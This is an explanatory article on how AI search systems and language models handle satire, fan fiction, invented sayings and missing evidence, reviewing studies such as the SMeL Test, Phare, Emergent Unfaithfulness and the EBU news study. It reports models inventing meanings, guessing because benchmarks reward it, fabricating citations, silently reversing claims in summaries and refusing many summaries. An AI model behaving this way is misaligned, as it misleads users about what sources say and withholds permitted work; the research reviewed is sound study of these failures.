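When an AI search answer repeats a joke, outsiders usually can't tell whether the model ignored a label identifying the source or never received one. Laboratory tests remove that doubt because the researchers choose the documents and put each one's web address above the text.

Ahdritz and Kleiman, at Harvard, published the SMeL Test (Synthetic Media Literacy Test) in August 2025. They had GPT-4o write documents in the style of seven sources. The most reliable were Encyclopaedia Britannica, the New York Times and Wikipedia. The others were Reddit, the anonymous forum 4chan, the fan-fiction site fanfiction.net, and rambling texts with no named author. The documents described invented government agencies, crimes and disasters, so a model could get information about them only from the documents.

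One invented agency, the National Institute for Disability Prevention and Rehabilitation Services, has an annual budget of $11 billion in the encyclopedia article. In the fan fiction, a character recalls reading that it has a "staggering $9.5 billion annual budget".

The researchers used such documents in three tasks:

- **A single source:** the model gets only the fan fiction and a question about the budget. It should answer "I don't know".
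- **A contradiction:** the model gets both documents and the same question. It should answer $11 billion.
- **A summary:** the model writes a factual text about the agency from a reliable and an unreliable document that contain different facts. It should leave out anything that only the unreliable document mentions.

In every task, the researchers added irrelevant web pages and instructed the model to judge the quality of its sources and discard the less trustworthy ones. These are the error rates when the unreliable source was fan fiction and the reliable one, if there was one, was Britannica:

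| Model | Released | Single source | Contradiction | Summary |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 2024 | 99.8% | 24.3% | 29.5% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet, without reasoning | February 2025 | 99.8% | 14.0% | 79.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro (preview) | March 2025 | 71.3% | 6.7% | 6.7% |
| o4-mini | April 2025 | 96.7% | 2.3% | 33.5% |
| o3 | April 2025 | 99.8% | 2.8% | 48.7% |

### One source and nothing to compare it with

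When given a single untrustworthy source, every model was wrong more than 35% of the time, and most were almost always wrong. Gemini 2.5 Pro did best, with error rates from 37% for 4chan to 71% for fan fiction. OpenAI's o3 answered from the unattributed texts in all 600 cases.

The prompt probably made this task harder than necessary. The instruction to remove "less trustworthy" sources implied a comparison, but the fan fiction was the only document about the agency. The model also had to write only the answer, so it couldn't explain that the $9.5 billion budget figure came from a short story. But the prompt allowed "I don't know" as an answer, and a careful person would have given it.

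This task is a laboratory version of a data void, like the search for how many rocks to eat.

### Two sources that disagree

The same models did far better when the input also included a reliable source. o3's error rate fell from 99.8% to 2.8%, even though the fan fiction and its web address were still there. Ahdritz and Kleiman conclude that models can distinguish between sources but have trouble ignoring text they are given. It is also easier to choose the better of two sources than to decide that the only source isn't good enough.

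The reasoning models in the table (Gemini 2.5 Pro, o4-mini and o3), which write out intermediate steps before they answer, did best on contradictions. Size mattered less, and among the open models, a version with many more parameters was often no better than a small one from the same family.

The summaries were harder because the two documents didn't contradict each other. Each contained a fact the other lacked, so o3 could include both, and it included the fan-fiction fact almost half the time. The glue tip may have got into Google's pizza overview the same way.

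Gemini 2.5 Pro made fewer such errors. In one of them, its reasoning included a warning that fan fiction is not a factual source and that the story should be used only if another document confirmed it. No other document did, but the model's draft still mentioned that the agency might run grant programmes, and the final summary named the "Climate Resilience Grant Program", which existed only in the story.

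To test whether the artificial documents had distorted the results, the researchers also took 413 pairs of real news articles, one from Reuters and one from an unreliable site, and inserted a made-up detail that differed between the two, such as the colour of a politician's shirt. Error rates rose from 20% to 29% for GPT-4o and from 9% to 24% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. Ahdritz and Kleiman suggest that the rates rose because both articles were written as news, whereas a 4chan post looks nothing like a New York Times article. If so, the models had relied partly on style, and the web address alone was a weaker signal.

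### Knowing which source is better and using it

Most of Gemini's errors on the real articles were abstentions. When the researchers asked it to explain one abstention, it replied that the documents gave different colours for Colin Powell's shirt, and that the one from Reuters was more trustworthy. It had identified the better source but hadn't used it, even though its instructions were to discard the weaker one. All the models in the SMeL Test could rank the sources correctly when asked directly.

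Wan and colleagues had found a related gap in the 2023 models that gave relevance more weight than signs of credibility. When asked to rate how convincing each paragraph was, those models gave ratings that had little to do with which paragraphs they followed.

Zhang, Jiang and Lu (2026), in *What Counts as Evidence?*, tested whether 13 models available by October 2026 accept the account of the source they identify as more reliable. In one test, two observers disagree about something such as an object's location. According to the prompt, trusted checks have confirmed seven of one observer's eight earlier reports, but only four of the other's. In separate requests, the researchers asked each model which observer had the better record and which account it accepted. They then swapped the records and changed nothing else.

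If past accuracy carries over, and both accounts were equally plausible to begin with, the more accurate observer is right with this probability:

(7/8 × 4/8) ÷ (7/8 × 4/8 + 1/8 × 4/8) = 7/8, or 87.5%

So a model that uses the records should always side with the more accurate observer, and should change sides whenever the records swap. The researchers call the two accounts A and B and measure:

effect = P(model chooses B | B's observer has the better record) − P(model chooses B | A's observer has the better record)

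The effect is 100 percentage points if the model always follows the better record and zero if the records make no difference. These are six of the results:

| Model | Identified the better record | Effect of swapping the records |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Sol | 100% | 100 points |
| Kimi-K2.6 | 100% | 88 points |
| Grok 4.3 | 100% | 73 points |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 99% | 33 points |
| GPT-5.4 | 100% | 6 points |
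| Qwen3.8-27B | 99.5% | 0 points |

All six models could identify the more accurate observer almost perfectly, but they ranged from relying fully on that information to ignoring it. GPT-5.4 did respond strongly to other evidence, with its choices shifting by 70 points depending on whether two reports came from separate observations or the same one.

The difference between GPT-5.4 and GPT-6 Sol is a good reason not to apply older results to newer models, even from the same company. The SMeL results stop at April 2025. GPT-6 Sol's perfect score doesn't show that it would have avoided o3's worst errors, because the prompt always contained a second account, and o3 already did well when it had one.

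Instructions helped some models. In Qwen3.5-27B, the effect of the records was only 1 point at first. It rose to 26 points when the researchers restated the relevant facts at the end of the prompt, and to 64 when they organised those facts by source and added a rule for weighing them. The smaller Qwen3.5-9B stayed below 1 point throughout. An AI search company could write such a rule into its prompts, but it would also have to supply a count of how often each web page's author has been right, because the pages don't include one.

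### Repetition can outweigh a good source

*Whose Facts Win?* (Schuster, Gautam and Markert, January 2026) examined what happens when a weak source's claim appears more than once. It tested 13 open models from the Qwen2.5, OLMo-2, Llama 3 and Gemma 3 families, all released between mid-2024 and March 2025. Each prompt contained two tables about a fictional person, building or product. The tables differed in one detail, such as a date of birth, and the model had to choose between the two values.

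The researchers first presented the tables without sources, then attributed each one to an invented source, and measured the change:

preference = P(A | sources named) − P(A | no sources named)

Suppose a model gives the date in table A a probability of 0.50 without sources, and 0.65 when table A comes from a government registry and table B from a newspaper. Its preference for the registry is the difference, 15 percentage points. Subtracting the probability without sources removes any tendency to favor one date regardless of source.

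The models mostly ranked sources in the same order. They ranked government agencies above newspapers, and 11 of the 13 ranked both above private individuals and social media accounts. They also ranked newspapers higher if they had a larger circulation, and accounts higher if they had more followers. This order is sensible for most questions, but it would not help a model recognise a joke in a popular newspaper.

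Repetition overturned it. The researchers set one table from a government agency against a claim from social media and repeated the claim in different ways:

| How the social media claim appeared | Average change in preference |
|---|---|
| In two tables, from two different accounts | 34 points |
| In two tables, both from the same account | 30 points |
| In one table, with two accounts named above it | 6 points |

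All 13 models switched to the social media claim in the first two cases but stayed with the government agency in the last. So the models were swayed by how often the text appeared, and hardly at all by how many people posted it. One account posting the same thing twice was nearly as effective as two accounts.

Telling models to assess credibility and ignore simple repetition weakened the effect of repetition, but usually not enough to restore the original ranking. Training worked better. The researchers trained a copy of Gemma 3 4B, a small model, to give the same probabilities for a prompt with a repeated table as the original model gave without the repetition. This training, combined with an instruction to consider credibility, reduced the effect of repetition by 78% when a government agency competed with social media accounts, a pairing that wasn't in the training data.

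These results make the copies of the Cwmbran story look more important. If an AI search system retrieves a joke from four websites and a correction from one, the joke has an advantage even if the correction comes from a better source. Removing duplicates is an obvious remedy, but it's hard to do well. AOL had rewritten the story, so a filter for identical text would have missed AOL's version. A filter that removed every page making the same claim would also discard confirmation from independent reporters.

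The experiment's artificial design may have exaggerated the effect. The models had to choose immediately, without reasoning, and the tables were identical except for the disputed detail. In the tests by Zhang and colleagues, repeating a report changed Qwen3.5-27B's choices by only 2 points, and adding a second person who passed on the same report changed them by 6 points. Replacing that shared report with a separate observation changed them by 59 points. The prompts stated where each report came from, which a system using the web often has to work out itself.

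### Questions taken from satire

The experiments described so far used fan fiction, invented observers and tables, but no published satire. *Phare* (Le Jeune, Malézieux and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark from the AI testing company Giskard, does use satire, but it doesn't give the model any web pages. A language model wrote the questions from ironic forum posts and articles in The Onion and its French and Spanish counterparts, Le Gorafi and El Mundo Today. 876 of the questions are public.

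Some questions are absurd, such as one about the name of the first canine president of the United States. The model passes if it refuses to play along, for example by replying that there was no such president. Other questions are reasonable, but the source gives a satirical answer. If the question is about the second most common cause of death in the United States and the source's joke answer is yoga, any other answer passes. Three other models judge each reply by majority vote.

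One test question was which country planned to send elite units to protect French institutions if the far-right party Rassemblement National won the elections. A model answered that Italy would send Carabinieri under a confidential agreement between President Macron and Prime Minister Meloni, and credited this to Le Monde, a serious newspaper. That answer would give readers less reason to suspect a joke than the original would.

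On Giskard's *Misinformation* results page for this part of the benchmark, Claude 3.7 Sonnet has the highest score among the older models, at 89.5% averaged over three languages. GPT-4o, from 2024, scored 68.1%, and Llama 4 Maverick, from April 2025, scored 65.0%.

The problem got worse when Le Jeune and colleagues asked for a concise answer. The scores of 11 of the 17 models changed significantly, and the largest drop was 20%. A model can go along with a false premise by giving just a name, but it needs a sentence or two to explain why the premise is false. This may matter for AI search, where companies often want a short answer at the top of the page.

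Giskard repeated the benchmark with newer models in December 2025. *Phare LLM benchmark V2* (Berenstein, 2025) compared GPT-5, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude 4.5 Sonnet with models about 18 months older and found little or no improvement in resistance to hallucination. Reasoning models were better at rejecting a false claim that a user stated outright, but had no advantage when the question subtly assumed it. The post lists as a finding that more capable models resist misinformation better, but later reports almost no link between capability and resistance. The models tested are now a year old, so the lack of progress may not extend to the models of late 2026.

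Phare tests how a model answers from memory. An error could mean that the model learned the joke in training or invented something to suit the question. An AI search system would normally have the satirical page in its input, which could help the model recognise the joke or give it a wrong answer to copy.

### Silent corrections

A model can also reject a false claim when the user only wanted to know what a document contained. For example, a user might ask for a summary of an article reporting that a large study found smoking harmless. If the model writes that the study found smoking harmful, it misrepresents the article, even though smoking is harmful.

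Zahraei, Singh and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Unfaithfulness*, tested how often this happens. In October 2026, they published a set of 940 pairs of documents. The two documents in a pair are the same except for the main claim, which agrees with what models normally hold to be true in one version and conflicts with it in the other. Both present the claim as the conclusion of a large study by several institutions. The researchers asked 22 versions of models for summaries and calculated:

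gap = share of faithful summaries when the claim agrees − share when it conflicts

Every model summarised the agreeable documents faithfully more often than the others, by 4 to 32 percentage points. A model that simply reports what it reads would show no gap. The gap was largest for Claude Sonnet 4.6, released in February 2026, which summarised 99% of the agreeable documents faithfully and 67% of the others. The researchers got similar results when they replaced the summary request with a question about each document, which is closer to what AI search does.

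These figures combine very different behaviour. When summarising documents with false or offensive claims about health, science and social groups, Tulu 3 70B, an open model from late 2024, silently reversed the claim in 47% of summaries. Claude Sonnet 4.6 did so in only 1%, but it refused to summarise 47% of the documents. When asked to reason first, it often described the source as fiction or satire. A refusal is inconvenient, but the reader can see it. The researchers also count a summary as unfaithful if it changes "confirmed" to "claims", although that change would help the reader of an answer based on a false page.

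Silent reversals were rare outside the artificial documents. Seven models given 328 real posts containing health misinformation produced only two reversals in 4,592 responses. More than a third of the summaries written without prior reasoning still departed from the posts, mostly by softening the claims. The researchers think reversals were rare because the claims in informal posts are less forceful than those in the main test's documents. If so, silent reversal is more likely with a hoax that looks like an official report than with a joke on a forum.

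### Training a model to follow sources and to correct them

Tulu's developers published versions of the model from several stages of training, so Zahraei and colleagues could see when the reversals began. After the developers had trained it on example answers, Tulu 3 70B faithfully summarised 91% of the documents with harmful claims and reversed 6%. The next stage was preference training, in which the model learns from pairs of answers, one marked as better. After that stage, 36% of the summaries were faithful and 47% were reversals.

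The researchers propose that the people or models that judged these pairs often rejected a faithful summary of a harmful claim because it seemed to spread the claim. A model trained on such judgements will avoid repeating false statements even when a user asks what a document says. To test this, they rebuilt the preference pairs for their own model so that the faithful summary was always the better answer. The gap fell from 22 points to 11, which supports the explanation, though half of the gap remained.

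An AI search company has a good reason to train its model to follow its sources rather than its training when the two disagree. The training data doesn't cover later events, so a correct report about a new mayor can contradict what the model learned, just as a spoof can. The model should follow the report and distrust the spoof, even though both conflict with its training.

Suppose pages contradict a model's memory in 100 cases, and the pages are right in 80 of them because something has changed. A model that always follows the page makes 20 errors, while one that always follows its memory makes 80. The company would reasonably choose to have the model follow pages, and some of the 20 errors would be jokes repeated as fact. On settled historical facts, the model's memory might be the better guide.

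A false page can make Google's two training aims for AI Mode, accuracy and support from the inputs, incompatible. In the footbridge example, the system might have only the spoof history, which gives 1832 instead of 1934:

| Answer, with a link to the spoof | Accurate | Supported by the page |
|---|---|---|
| "It opened in 1832." | No | Yes |
| "It opened in 1934." | Yes | No |
| "The linked page gives 1832, but other evidence points to 1934." | Yes | Yes, for what it attributes to the page |

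The last answer includes an explicit caveat, so the reader learns what the page contains and that the model has information against it. With the silent correction to 1934, a reader who follows the link finds a different date and no explanation. The reader also isn't warned that the page is unreliable, which might matter if they use the rest of it.

In the example of the 100 disagreements, 80 of the caveats would cast doubt on a correct page. Caveats also require the model to have information that contradicts the page. A model without it can still name the kind of source, for instance by answering that the only figure it found comes from a story on a fan-fiction site. The SMeL Test didn't allow that answer.

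Telling a model to stick to the source can make its summaries less faithful. Zahraei and colleagues tested such an instruction on 15 models, and most improved but five got worse. One of the five was Gemma 3 12B, from March 2025. Without the instruction, it often reported offensive claims about social groups accurately and added a separate disclaimer, which the researchers count as faithful. The instruction prohibited adding any knowledge, opinion or judgement, which ruled out the disclaimers, and the model's share of faithful summaries for these claims fell by 26 percentage points.

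## Invented sayings and answers made up when the search finds nothing

In April 2025, people found that they could type a nonsense phrase into Google, add the word "meaning" and get an AI Overview that explained it as a real saying. The best-known example was "you can't lick a badger twice", which Greg Jenner posted on Bluesky. Tangermann reports in *You Can’t Lick a Badger Twice* that the overview presented it as an idiom meaning that nobody can trick the same person a second time.

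Willison, a software developer who blogs about language models, tried "A swan won't prevent a hurricane", a saying he had just made up. According to the overview, it meant that someone harmless and well-intentioned can't stop a large, destructive event. The swan was "a symbol of something small, harmless, and insignificant", and the hurricane was something overwhelming. Links below this led to a LinkedIn article about Hurricane Milton as a possible "black swan event", meaning a rare disaster that hardly anyone expects, and to a 2014 article called "Coping with Black Swans".

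For the invented saying, the model supplied the content itself, so the answer was an unsupported claim rather than a source error like the joke about eating rocks, which came from a web page. Android Authority's *Hilarious gibberish or AI's fatal flaw?* (2025) describes similar tests, in which Google's results page even displayed a message that there were no results for the exact phrase.

The interpretation of the swan is sensible, and a person who used the phrase would probably mean something like that, but the claim that it is a saying is false. Other explanations were worse. When Engadget's *You can trick Google's AI Overviews into explaining made-up idioms* tested "You can't golf without a fish", the overview suggested that a golf ball might count as a fish because of its shape.

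Google told Android Authority that these were "false premise" searches, for which its systems look for the most relevant results in the limited content available. It also said that improvements keep overviews from appearing for data voids, which prevents misleading or satirical content from surfacing. The data void explanation fits the rocks answer better than the swan answer, because no misleading page surfaced for the swan.

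Google's 2022 example of a false premise, that Snoopy assassinated Abraham Lincoln, contradicts well-known facts, but the invented saying "A swan won't prevent a hurricane" is a true sentence and no odder than many real proverbs.

### From a nonsense phrase to an explanation

Google hasn't explained how the system produced any particular answer, but the general design of these systems suggests a likely sequence.

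The error starts with the question, which assumes that the saying exists. That is usually true, because most people look up phrases they have read or heard. It is also usually true in the text a model learns from, where the words "this saying means" nearly always follow a real saying. The most probable continuation is therefore an explanation, and a denial that the saying exists is rare.

The search then returns the closest pages it can find, even if none is very close. Pages about black swans and hurricanes match both nouns in Willison's phrase, though they have nothing to do with a proverb.

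Finally, the model writes the usual kind of answer to such a question. It repeats the phrase, gives a general lesson and explains the symbols. It doesn't need the pages for this, because it can work from the phrase alone, using the fact that hurricanes are destructive and swans can't stop them. The system adds the links, which Willison thought made the answer look more credible than it was.

People often misremember sayings, so a system that refused to explain any phrase without an exact match would avoid some invented meanings but also turn away people asking about real proverbs. Someone who searches for "a stitch on time saves ten" may get no exact match and still want the proverb explained. If 90 of every 100 unmatched phrases were misquoted proverbs, a system that always gave an explanation would help 90 people and mislead 10. Its developers would have little reason to change it unless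 errors harmed them more than refusals did.

### Why guessing pays

OpenAI's paper *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai et al.) makes a general argument of this kind, with one explanation for the first stage of training and another for the later stages.

In the first stage, some errors are unavoidable because some facts follow no pattern. A model can learn spelling from patterns but has to memorise each birthday separately. The paper estimates that if 20% of birthday facts appear exactly once in the training text, the model will get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong, even if the text contains no mistakes. Kalai and his co-authors asked DeepSeek-V3, an open model, for Kalai's birthday and told it to respond only if it knew. In three attempts it gave 3 July, 15 June and 1 January, all of them wrong, as his birthday is in autumn.

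Later training could teach the model to abstain, but the tests that developers compete on discourage this. Most give 1 point for a right answer and 0 for anything else. If the model has a probability p of being right, its average score for guessing is:

p × 1 + (1 − p) × 0 = p

A guess made at 20% confidence earns 0.2 points on average, while an honest "I don't know" earns nothing. Over 1,000 such questions, a model that always guesses scores about 200 points and gives about 800 false answers.

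If a wrong answer costs 1 point, the same guess earns 0.2 − 0.8 = −0.6, and guessing pays only above 50% confidence. To make it pay only above some other threshold t, the test can subtract t/(1 − t) points for each error. The average score is then:

p − (1 − p) × t/(1 − t)

This is positive only when p is greater than t. A threshold of 75% requires a penalty of 3 points, and one of 90% requires 9. (The paper prints 2 for the 75% threshold, but its formula gives 3.)

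Nine of the ten popular benchmarks the paper examined gave no credit for "I don't know", and the tenth gave at most partial credit. OpenAI wants test designers to add a confidence threshold for answering to the questions in these main benchmarks, because adding a few hallucination tests won't outweigh the hundreds that reward guessing.

Results that OpenAI published for two of its models on SimpleQA, a test of short factual questions, show how much the scoring matters. The last two columns apply the two scoring rules to those results:

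| Model | Right | Wrong | Abstained | Score per 100 questions, no penalty | Score per 100 questions, 1-point penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| o4-mini | 24% | 75% | 1% | 24 | −51 |
| gpt-5-thinking-mini | 22% | 26% | 52% | 22 | −4 |

o4-mini scores slightly higher than the other model under the usual scoring rule, although it gives nearly three times as many false answers. When wrong answers are penalized, it scores much lower than the other model, and both would score below a model that never answered.

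According to the paper, web search doesn't remove the incentive, because a test without penalties still rewards a guess when the search finds no clear answer. A model trained to do well on such tests may therefore learn to attempt an answer about the swan too, though this is an inference, since the paper doesn't discuss invented sayings.

### Whether rewards are the cause

*Incentives or Ontology?* (2025) rejects OpenAI's account. It argues that a model can't choose between guessing and withholding an answer, because all it does is generate text. On this view, incentives could change the style of the text but not the cause of the errors.

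However, a model can also generate "I don't know", and the two SimpleQA results show that one model can do so far more often than another. There is also evidence that abstention can depend on what a model has learned. In *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* (2026), researchers estimated GPT-4o's confidence from the probabilities it gave to its answers, then let it abstain. It abstained more often when its confidence was lower. At about 77% confidence it abstained half the time, although the researchers hadn't given it a threshold.

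Showing that rewards cause the guessing is harder. *Are Fake Citations a Form of Reward Hacking?* (Naboulsi, 2026) tested this by measuring how often models invented references. It used 900 questions on law, science and medicine, a third of which had no correct citation. The fabrication rate in open models was 4.8% before the later stages of training and 56.7% after. Asking for sources raised the rate sharply in the fully trained models but not in most of the earlier versions.

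We would expect both results if OpenAI's account were right. But Naboulsi also predicted that the increase would be largest where fabrication was most tempting, and it wasn't. Naboulsi concludes that rewards are a possible but unproven cause, because the models may instead have learned to follow instructions. That explanation fits the invented sayings well, since someone who types "meaning" has asked for a meaning, and a model trained to follow instructions will supply one. If this is the cause, penalties for wrong answers would help only if they also taught the model to question the request.

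The proposed remedy has had mixed results so far. Moon (2026), in *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance*, gave small open models questions with a stated threshold of 75%. Telling them to reply only with an answer or "I abstain" raised the average abstention rate from 20% to 91%. But with that instruction in place, raising the threshold from 50% to 90% lowered the rate by less than one percentage point, when it should have increased it.

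OpenAI recommends tests with stated thresholds, but these models had not learned from such tests. When Moon trained one of them to use two thresholds, it still didn't follow new thresholds consistently. Larger models seem to respond better. Moon cites a 2026 case study by Kalai and colleagues in which four leading models abstained more often as the threshold rose. At thresholds of 75% and 90%, all four still scored lower than a model that always abstains.

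### Pages that are relevant but not enough

Web pages ought to make it easier to abstain, because the model can check whether they contain an answer. But Joren and colleagues found that three leading models of 2024 abstained less often when they had pages to read:

| Model | Abstained without pages | Abstained with pages | Wrong when the pages lacked the answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 100% | 18.6% | 40.4% |
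| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 84.1% | 52% | 36.5% |
| GPT-4o | 34.4% | 31.2% | 15.4% |

Some of this drop is desirable, since many of the pages did contain the answer. The last column is more worrying. It covers a separate set of about 50 difficult questions for which people had confirmed that the pages did not contain enough information to answer. Gemini still gave wrong answers to two in five of them.

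Two of the study's co-authors at Google, Rashtchian and Juan, reported a larger effect for Gemma, a smaller model, in *Deeper insights into retrieval augmented generation* (2025). Gemma answered 10.2% of questions wrongly when given no pages and 66.1% when given pages with too little information. The second figure covers only questions for which the search returned insufficient pages, and these may have been harder to begin with.

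Joren and colleagues suggest that any related text may raise a model's confidence. This could explain why the model still answered when the search returned pages about black swans. The pages matched the words of the question, so the model may have treated them as support.

The researchers also tried to train Mistral 7B, a small open model, to abstain. They used 2,000 example questions and changed the answer to "I don't know" for 400 of those whose pages lacked enough information to answer them. After this training, the model's abstention rate on one set of multi-step questions fell from 11.8% to 2.2%, and its rate of wrong answers rose from 59.4% to 74.8%. Training only on real answers had eliminated abstention entirely, so the 400 examples had some effect, but not enough to offset the rest of the training.

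### Evidence that the model had and didn't use

A model can also give a wrong answer when its search does return results. Walters, Chen and Toni (2026), in *Retrieved but Not Read*, collected 225 facts that had changed since the models were trained, such as footballers' clubs and companies' chief executives. In August 2026, they asked GPT-5.6 Luna, a light OpenAI model with built-in web search, whether Alex Chriss was the chief executive of PayPal. Enrique Lores had taken over on 1 March. The model ran one search, got 18 results, opened none of them and answered yes, with a link to an outdated article on PayPal's website.

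Of the plain questions Luna answered, it got 93.5% right. But in more than half of its searches it relied only on snippets, the short extracts that appear with each search result. To compare models, the researchers gave Luna and six open model configurations the same search results. Answers based only on snippets were out of date 6.4% of the time, compared with 1.3% when the model cited a page it had opened.

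That comparison doesn't prove that reading helps, because the models may have opened pages for easier questions. In a more convincing test, Gemma 4 31B accepted an outdated claim about sport in 14 of 50 cases when it had to find the page itself, and in none when the researchers put the page in its prompt. A smaller model, Qwen3 8B, still accepted 8 of 49 with the page in its prompt, half as many as when it had to find the page. Measurements of Qwen's internal activity showed that in failed cases the new club ranked above the old one at first, but the order reversed in the final stages of processing.

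Answering from snippets also makes it easier to miss a joke, since a snippet, like a passage, can contain the claim without its disclaimer.

Reading more pages only partly helps, because they may disagree. In *Where and Why Search-Augmented LLMs Fail When Reasoning over Rapidly Evolving Knowledge*, Hu, Singh and colleagues (2026) tested models on difficult questions whose answers change quickly. Search raised GPT-5.4's accuracy from 48.6% to 70.1% and Gemini 3.1 Pro's from 34.0% to 64.6%.

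To find the cause of the remaining errors, the researchers repeated each failed question with only the pages that contained the answer. If the model then answered correctly, they added the other pages back. If it failed again, those pages had misled it. This distraction was the main problem for the leading models, ahead of failures to find the right page.

A model can't resolve conflicts between pages just by choosing the newest one. In one example, the question is who holds the record for Album of the Year wins. An older page reports a tie between Tom Coyne and Serban Ghenea. A newer one names Taylor Swift, but only as the record holder among artists, and a made-up page from an unreliable source names someone else. The Swift page is true but answers a narrower question. A model has to check what each page is about, as well as its date and publisher.

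### Searching again and giving up

Some newer systems check whether they have enough evidence before answering. *Unlocking dependable responses with Gemini Enterprise Agent Platform’s Agentic RAG* (Rashtchian and Juan, 2026) describes a Google product that searches a company's own documents. One component compares the question with the retrieved text and a draft answer, lists what is missing and requests another search. In the paper's example, a doctor asks about a patient's medication, diet and allergies. The first search finds nothing about allergies, so the system searches again for "rashes". In a test with four document collections, the system answered 90.1% of multi-step questions correctly.

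Repeated searching works well when the answer exists somewhere. For an invented saying, every further search will fail, and at some point the system has to stop and tell the user it found nothing. More searching could do harm if it eventually turns up a hoax, which the system can accept as sufficient evidence.

A model that refused to answer whenever the evidence was incomplete would withhold many correct answers. The leading models that Joren and colleagues tested answered 35% to 62% of questions correctly even when the pages were insufficient, mostly, the researchers believe, because they had learned the answers in training. Suppose a model would get 40 of 100 such questions right and 60 wrong. Refusing them all prevents 60 errors but loses 40 useful answers, which is worthwhile only if an error does at least two-thirds as much harm as a right answer does good. That is probably true of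 a question about drug doses, but less clearly true of one about a proverb.

In Moon's results, each model got between 35% and 61% of the questions right when it had to answer all of them. With the "I abstain" line, the models answered only 9% on average, so they must have withheld correct answers to at least a quarter of the questions.

A better way of choosing which questions to answer reduces the loss. Terven, Córdova-Esparza and colleagues (2026), in *Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?*, trained a separate component to decide whether to release the answers of Qwen3-14B, an open model without web search. They compared it with a simpler filter based on the model's own confidence. Converted to 1,000 trivia questions, their averages are roughly:

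| Method | Right answers | Wrong answers | Abstentions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Confidence filter | 156 | 46 | 798 |
| Trained component | 264 | 45 | 691 |

The trained component let through about 108 more right answers without adding errors, but it still left more than two-thirds of the questions unanswered. On a second set of questions, it scored worse under the study's rule than if it had answered none of them. So a developer can't assume that a component tuned on one kind of question will work on another.

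Live Science published an essay objecting that OpenAI's confidence thresholds would spoil the experience of using a chatbot. That worry is reasonable if the chatbot can only answer or say "I don't know". But OpenAI acknowledges in its paper that a model can also hedge, leave out a doubtful detail or ask a question, none of which fits the paper's three categories of right, wrong and abstain. For the swan saying, the system could have replied that it found no record of it and then suggested what it might mean, with no loss to the user. A question about a birthday is harder to answer this way, because "sometime in autumn" is honest but may not help the person asking.

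## What broadcasters found when they put news questions to four assistants

Most of the tests described so far used questions that researchers had invented or picked because they were difficult. In 2025, public broadcasters asked AI assistants the sort of question their audiences type into a search box, such as "Who is the Pope?" and "Is Türkiye in the EU?". The BBC led the study, and the European Broadcasting Union (EBU), an alliance of public broadcasters, coordinated it. The EBU's *News Integrity in AI Assistants* (2025) gives the full account.

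Between 24 May and 10 June 2025, 22 broadcasters from 18 countries, working in 14 languages, each put the same 30 core questions to the free versions of ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity. All four assistants could search the web. Some broadcasters added questions about local or national stories. Each question began with a request such as "Use NPR sources where possible", because the broadcasters wanted to see how the assistants treated their journalism. Many broadcasters normally block AI companies from their websites but lifted the blocks for the test. Afterwards, 271 journalists graded the answers without knowing which assistant had written them.

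### What counted as a significant issue

The journalists graded each answer on five criteria:

- **Accuracy:** whether the facts and any direct quotes were right.
- **Sourcing:** whether the linked pages backed the claims.
- **Opinion and fact:** whether a reader could tell one from the other.
- **Editorialisation:** whether the assistant had added a judgement of its own that seemed to come from the broadcaster.
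- **Context:** whether a non-expert would have enough information to understand the answer.

They rated each criterion "no issues", "some issues", "significant issues" or "don't know". An inaccuracy was significant if it could materially mislead the reader. An answer with no link to a specific page automatically had a significant sourcing issue, even if everything in it was true.

Under these rules, 45% of the answers had at least one significant issue, and 81% had at least some issue. Sourcing was a significant issue in 31% of answers, and accuracy in 20%. The EBU's press release *Largest study of its kind shows AI assistants misrepresent news content* (2025) states in its full headline that this happens "45% of the time". That overstates the finding, because a correct answer that lacks a link can count towards the 45% without misrepresenting the news.

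The assistants differed most in their sourcing. These are the shares of answers with significant issues, with the last four columns worked out from the EBU's counts:

| Assistant | Any issue | Sourcing | Facts, leaving out quotes | Context | Opinion given as fact |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini | 76% | 72% | 14% | 13% | 6% |
| Copilot | 37% | 15% | 18% | 23% | 6% |
| ChatGPT | 36% | 24% | 20% | 10% | 8% |
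| Perplexity | 30% | 15% | 16% | 10% | 6% |

Gemini had significant issues in 76% of its answers, by far the highest share, compared with about 34% for the other three assistants together. Gemini's high share was mostly due to missing or mismatched links, and 42% of its answers had no link to a specific page. It made the fewest significant errors of fact, but a fifth of its answers with direct quotes had significant problems in the quotes. With quotes included, all four assistants had accuracy problems in 18% to 22% of answers.

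Many of the factual errors were outdated information. ChatGPT, Copilot and Gemini all named Francis as the current Pope in late May, five weeks after his death. Copilot's answer also gave the date he died.

News reports usually put the sample at about 3,000 answers, but the percentages come from 2,709. The 22 broadcasters produced 23 sets of answers, because Finland's Yle worked in both Finnish and Swedish. With 30 core questions and four assistants, each set could have had 120 answers, for a total of 2,760. In 51 cases the assistant refused, the broadcaster failed to get an answer or nobody was available to grade it, which leaves 2,709. The journalists also graded 353 answers to local questions, bringing the total to 3,062. The EBU left the local answers out of its main figures because each broadcaster had chosen different questions.

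### A comedy segment as evidence

On 4 June 2025, Radio France asked Gemini in French whether Elon Musk had done a Nazi salute, referring to a gesture he made at Donald Trump's inauguration rally that year. Gemini replied that, according to sources from radiofrance.fr, Musk "allegedly gave a Nazi salute". Its evidence was a satirical segment called "Charline Explodes the Facts", from which it quoted a lewd pun about Musk's right arm. Gemini gave the segment's title but didn't say it was satire.

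The link beside this claim led to a video from the Telegraph, a British newspaper, which contained none of the information in the answer and mentioned neither the pun nor Radio France. Gemini also slightly changed the wording of a quote from the segment.

Nobody has explained how Gemini found the segment. Radio France publishes a transcript, and if Gemini's system used it, it got the jokes without the comedian's delivery, which is much of how listeners know not to take them literally, though the title was still a fair clue. A data void is an unlikely explanation because the organisers chose questions that as many of the broadcasters as possible had covered, so Radio France probably had serious reports on the subject. The request to use Radio France's material may have made the mistake more likely by sending Gemini to a site that publishes both news and comedy.

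The journalist who graded the answer objected that Gemini had spread false information under Radio France's name without saying that the source was humorous.

Perplexity made different mistakes on the same question for two other broadcasters. For the Dutch broadcaster NOS/NPO, it linked to De Speld, a satirical news site, without identifying it as satire. For Georgia's GPB, it found nothing about the salute on the broadcaster's site and concluded that, according to the site, Musk had not made one.

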